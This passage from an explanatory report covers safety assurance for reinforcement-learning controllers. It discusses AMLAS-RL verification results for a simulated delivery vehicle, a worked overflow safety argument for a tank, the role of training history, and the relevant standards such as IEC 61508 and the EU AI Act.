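Much of the difficulty lies in the word "acceptably", because the people affected may disagree about which risks are worth taking. Bragg and Habli also point out that a wrong decision is not always unsafe, and that excessive constraints can reduce safety. For example, a tank policy can't learn to recover from a high level if it never encounters one during training. A simulator lets it practise this without harm.

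They also call for *leading indicators*, which are warning signs before an accident. For the tank, one could be the number of times the level passes 9 cm each month. More speculatively, they ask whether a learning system could update its own safety case, an idea they call highly contentious. An obvious objection is that one fault could then corrupt both the controller and the argument that it is safe.

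### AMLAS-RL, stage by stage

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out a more practical method in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. AMLAS has six stages, and each produces evidence and part of the safety argument. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples such as photographs of road signs. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapted it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. Their example is a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle.

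In the scoping stage, which is unchanged, engineers analyse the hazards of the whole system and assign safety requirements to the learned component. The vehicle must reach its destination before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions. It may spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and hit the obstacle in no more than 10% of missions.

In the next stage, engineers turn these into requirements for the learned model. In supervised learning, the requirements can apply to single outputs. For example, the box a network draws around a pedestrian must be no more than 10% too large. A single command from a policy is harder to judge, so Imrie and colleagues apply the requirements to whole sequences of behaviour. Engineers also identify where the requirements conflict with the goal, as when a short cut runs through an unsafe zone, because the reward must balance the two.

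Defining unsafe behaviour can be hard even with expert help. Paterson and colleagues describe how others applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a reinforcement-learning program that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments were unsafe and how the program could contribute to them.

AMLAS-RL changes data management more than any other part of AMLAS. AMLAS requires separate data sets for training, internal testing and verification. A reinforcement-learning program generates its own data, so AMLAS-RL replaces the data sets with a plan for each activity. An independent team writes the verification plan, which the developers don't see during development.

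In reinforcement learning, the four properties that AMLAS requires of data apply to the simulator and the way training uses it. The inputs must match those of the real sensors (relevance), the dynamics must be right (accuracy), the simulator must cover the operating conditions (completeness), and training must visit important states often enough (balance). A tank simulator that leaves out overflow, for example, is incomplete. In *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning*, Imrie and Stefanakos (2025) describe a York project on a robot arm for handling radioactive material. They plan to include the accuracy of the physics engine in their evidence.

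In the model-learning stage, the development log now has to include the reward function and any separate cost function. Developers can train several candidate models, even with different rewards, and use the internal tests to choose between them. The independent team then verifies the chosen model, with emphasis on situations likely to be dangerous, and a high reward is not enough for the model to pass.

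In the deployment stage, the model is tested in the complete system. The error log for this stage has to record sequences of commands, because one command may look harmless alone. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that always drives in reverse, which could earn a high reward but endanger the goods.

#### Results for the vehicle

Imrie and colleagues trained the vehicle with DDPG, the method used in Siraskar's valve study. The verification team ran tests, and also built a simplified probability model of the vehicle's behaviour from 5,000 missions and checked it with formal verification software.

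| Test | Reached the goal | Mean time in unsafe zones (steps) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, 1,000 random missions | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Verification team, 500 random missions | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Formal check of the probability model | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |
| Verification team, 250 missions starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |

The vehicle appeared to pass everything except the tests that began 20 to 30 cm from the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues concluded that the vehicle did not meet its requirements, recommended returning to the data-management stage, and never reached deployment. The example supports independent tests of difficult cases, because the random tests and the formal check both missed the problem.

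The earlier passes were also less conclusive than they look. With a 60.2% success rate in 1,000 missions, the true rate could be between about 57% and 63%, so the test can't show that the vehicle meets the 60% requirement. The limit on steps in unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the developers compared it with the average across missions. If half the missions spent two steps in unsafe zones and the other half spent 30, the average would be an acceptable 16 even though half the missions broke the limit.

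Some of the paper's formulas also contain errors. The reward formula subtracts penalties that are already negative, which would reward collisions. The formal requirement for reaching the goal refers to the collision state. These are probably typing errors, since the surrounding text makes the intention clear. In a real safety case, an assessor would have to compare the formulas with the code, because the same error in the code could invalidate the evidence.

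The example covers one vehicle, trained with a single seed. The simulator also serves as the operating environment, so there is no sim-to-real gap to test. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the work with a physical robot.

### A short argument for the tank

Suppose that the tank holds a corrosive liquid, its rim is at 12 cm, and the owner will accept no more than one overflow in 1,000 years. At 10 cm, a high-level switch with its own sensor closes a separate shut-off valve, whatever the policy commands. The top claim is that policy version 7, with set points between 2 and 8 cm, keeps overflows within the owner's limit. The argument has five supporting claims:

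- **Protection:** the switch and shut-off valve fail at most once in every 100 times they have to act.
- **Control:** the policy lets the level reach 10 cm at most once in ten years.
- **Identity:** the file in service is the one that passed the tests.
- **Supervision:** operators can recognise a faulty policy and switch to the PID controller.
- **Change:** after a change to the plant, the PID runs the tank until a retrained policy passes the tests.

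Together, the protection and control claims give one overflow in 1,000 years (10 × 100). This calculation assumes the two failures are independent. If the policy and the switch shared a level sensor, one stuck sensor could both cause the high level and prevent the shut-off.

The protection switch makes the claim about the controller much easier to test. If high levels occur at a constant average rate, 30 simulated years without one are enough to claim, with 95% confidence, that they occur at most once in ten years on average. Without the switch, the policy alone would have to meet the limit of one overflow in 1,000 years, and testing that to the same confidence would take about 3,000 simulated years without an overflow.

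| Evidence | Claim it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and maintenance records of the switch | Protection | Tests may miss a fault shared with the policy |
| Acceptance tests | Control | They cover one policy and a chosen mix of scenarios |
| Command travel and reversals | Control | Smooth commands can still be wrong |
| Training and operating logs | Identity and change | A complete log can describe a poor procedure |
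| Learning curves | Change, weakly | The reward may omit overflow |
| Results from different seeds | Change | Every run may share the same simulator error |
| Explanations of commands | Supervision, if trials show that operators catch more faults | A convincing explanation can be false |

Command analysis can also affect the protection claim. If the high-level switch closed the same valve that the policy controls, a chattering policy could wear out that valve and disable the protection. This is one reason to use a separate shut-off valve.

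To support the identity claim, the log should include the reward, seed, software versions, simulator settings, the rule for choosing the policy and a digital fingerprint of the weights. An engineer can then compare this fingerprint with that of the file in service. If rerunning the training with the same seed produces different weights, the log is incomplete or the process contains uncontrolled randomness.

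### Whether training history matters

*Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) distinguishes between an AI system that is safe and one that people use safely. If a plant has a verified, independent safety function, a bad command can trigger a shutdown but should not cause an accident. The paper therefore treats unexpected commands as a reliability problem. To prevent too many shutdowns, a monitor can return control to the old controller. The safety case then has to show that the AI and the monitor can't interfere with the safety function.

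One approach treats the AI as a black box and would even allow it to keep learning in service. Under this approach, an erratic learning curve has no bearing on safety. The AI is also free to use unfamiliar commands, whereas a monitor that checks every command against fixed rules might reject one that is better than the old controller's. ENEOS Materials likewise never relied on its learned policy as the only safety barrier.

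The safety case is weaker when a plant has no independent safety function. Winther and Fredriksen say that engineers then have to prove that the monitor detects trouble in time, that the old controller can recover from the state the plant is in at that point, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can disable the old controller. Whether this is possible depends on how fast the plant changes. A slow tank may allow enough time, but a tokamak whose coils need 10,000 commands a second allows very little.

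The policy affects the accident rate even with independent protection. If the tank policy let the level reach 10 cm once a month instead of once in ten years, the same switch would allow an overflow about every eight years. Measuring how often the level reaches 10 cm requires testing the policy, because a smooth learning curve does not show this.

The case for examining the training history starts from AMLAS, by Hawkins and colleagues, which includes claims that the developers chose a suitable type of model, tuned it properly and followed an appropriate process. The development log is the evidence for these claims. An assessor may reasonably ask why the training history matters if the finished policy passes its tests.

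Passing an acceptance test is weaker evidence that a policy is good when most training runs produce bad ones. Suppose that a test passes every good policy and 5% of bad ones. About 0.6% of the policies that pass will be bad if 90% of training runs produce good policies, but about 31% will be bad if only 10% do. A stricter test that passes only one bad policy in 1,000 would reduce the 31% to about 0.9%. Strict tests can therefore largely make up for unreliable training, but the assessor needs the training results to know how strict the tests must be.

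A fault in the simulator can also make training erratic. If the acceptance tests use the same simulator, they may contain the same fault, so the developer should find the cause of the erratic training before relying on the tests.

Repeatable training is no guarantee of a good policy either, since every seed would have failed on the wrongly scaled heater.

The training history matters most when the plant changes. Paterson and colleagues apply their deployment checks to every update of a learned component as well as to its first release. Suppose a new pump makes the controller unsuitable and the developer has to train a replacement. If only one training run in five produces an acceptable policy, the developer needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of getting at least one. If each run took 39 hours, as Siraskar's staged training did, 14 consecutive runs would take almost 23 days.

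The delay is a safety problem only if the PID cannot run the tank safely in the meantime, or if the owner keeps using version 7 because no replacement is ready. Before version 7 enters service, the developer can rehearse the change by altering the pump in the simulator, retraining with several seeds and counting how many policies pass.

When a plant runs one frozen policy and has independent protection, direct tests and the safeguards are much better evidence of safety than the learning curve. If the owner expects to retrain the controller over many years, the safety case also needs evidence that the training procedure works repeatedly.

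### Laws and standards

The 1974 Act is binding in Britain, but it doesn't prescribe how to train or test a controller. The European Union's AI Act is also binding. As adopted in 2024, it classes AI as high-risk when used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Its duties for such systems include technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight and a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. These duties take effect in stages, so a plant owner has to check which apply.

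Technical standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them. The main international standard for electronic safety systems is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It would apply to the tank's high-level switch, and to the policy if the policy performed a safety function. The second edition dates from 2010, and a third is in preparation. On 29 May 2026, the IEC registered the final text of Part 2, on complete electronic systems, for formal approval. It registered Part 3, on software, on 1 June.

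BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, a British consultation draft of Part 1 of the new edition, divides AI software into classes. The standard applies to class I software and, together with extra requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, to class II software. The scope of Part 1 includes no similar provision for class III software, although the standard's safety levels can still apply to the hardware that runs it.

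BSI's draft of Part 3 includes requirements for support tools, such as tools for development, testing and configuration management (tracking versions and changes). If the tank policy performed a safety function, its training program and simulator would probably count as support tools. A change to the simulator would then need the same careful records as a change to the policy.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report, gives the most relevant advice on independent protection. It covers three uses: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps to design safety functions. The tank's high-level switch is an example of the second. A program that learned fixed gains for a safety-related PID controller would be an example of the third.

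ISO/IEC TS 22440 covers the same uses but contains requirements. According to the German standards body DIN, Part 1 is for use alongside existing functional-safety standards. Part 3, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025) say in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* that AI in safety-critical machinery creates substantial problems for conformity assessment, partly because its behaviour comes from data. An owner who needs approval soon will therefore probably find a conventional high-level switch easier to certify than a learned policy that performs the same function.
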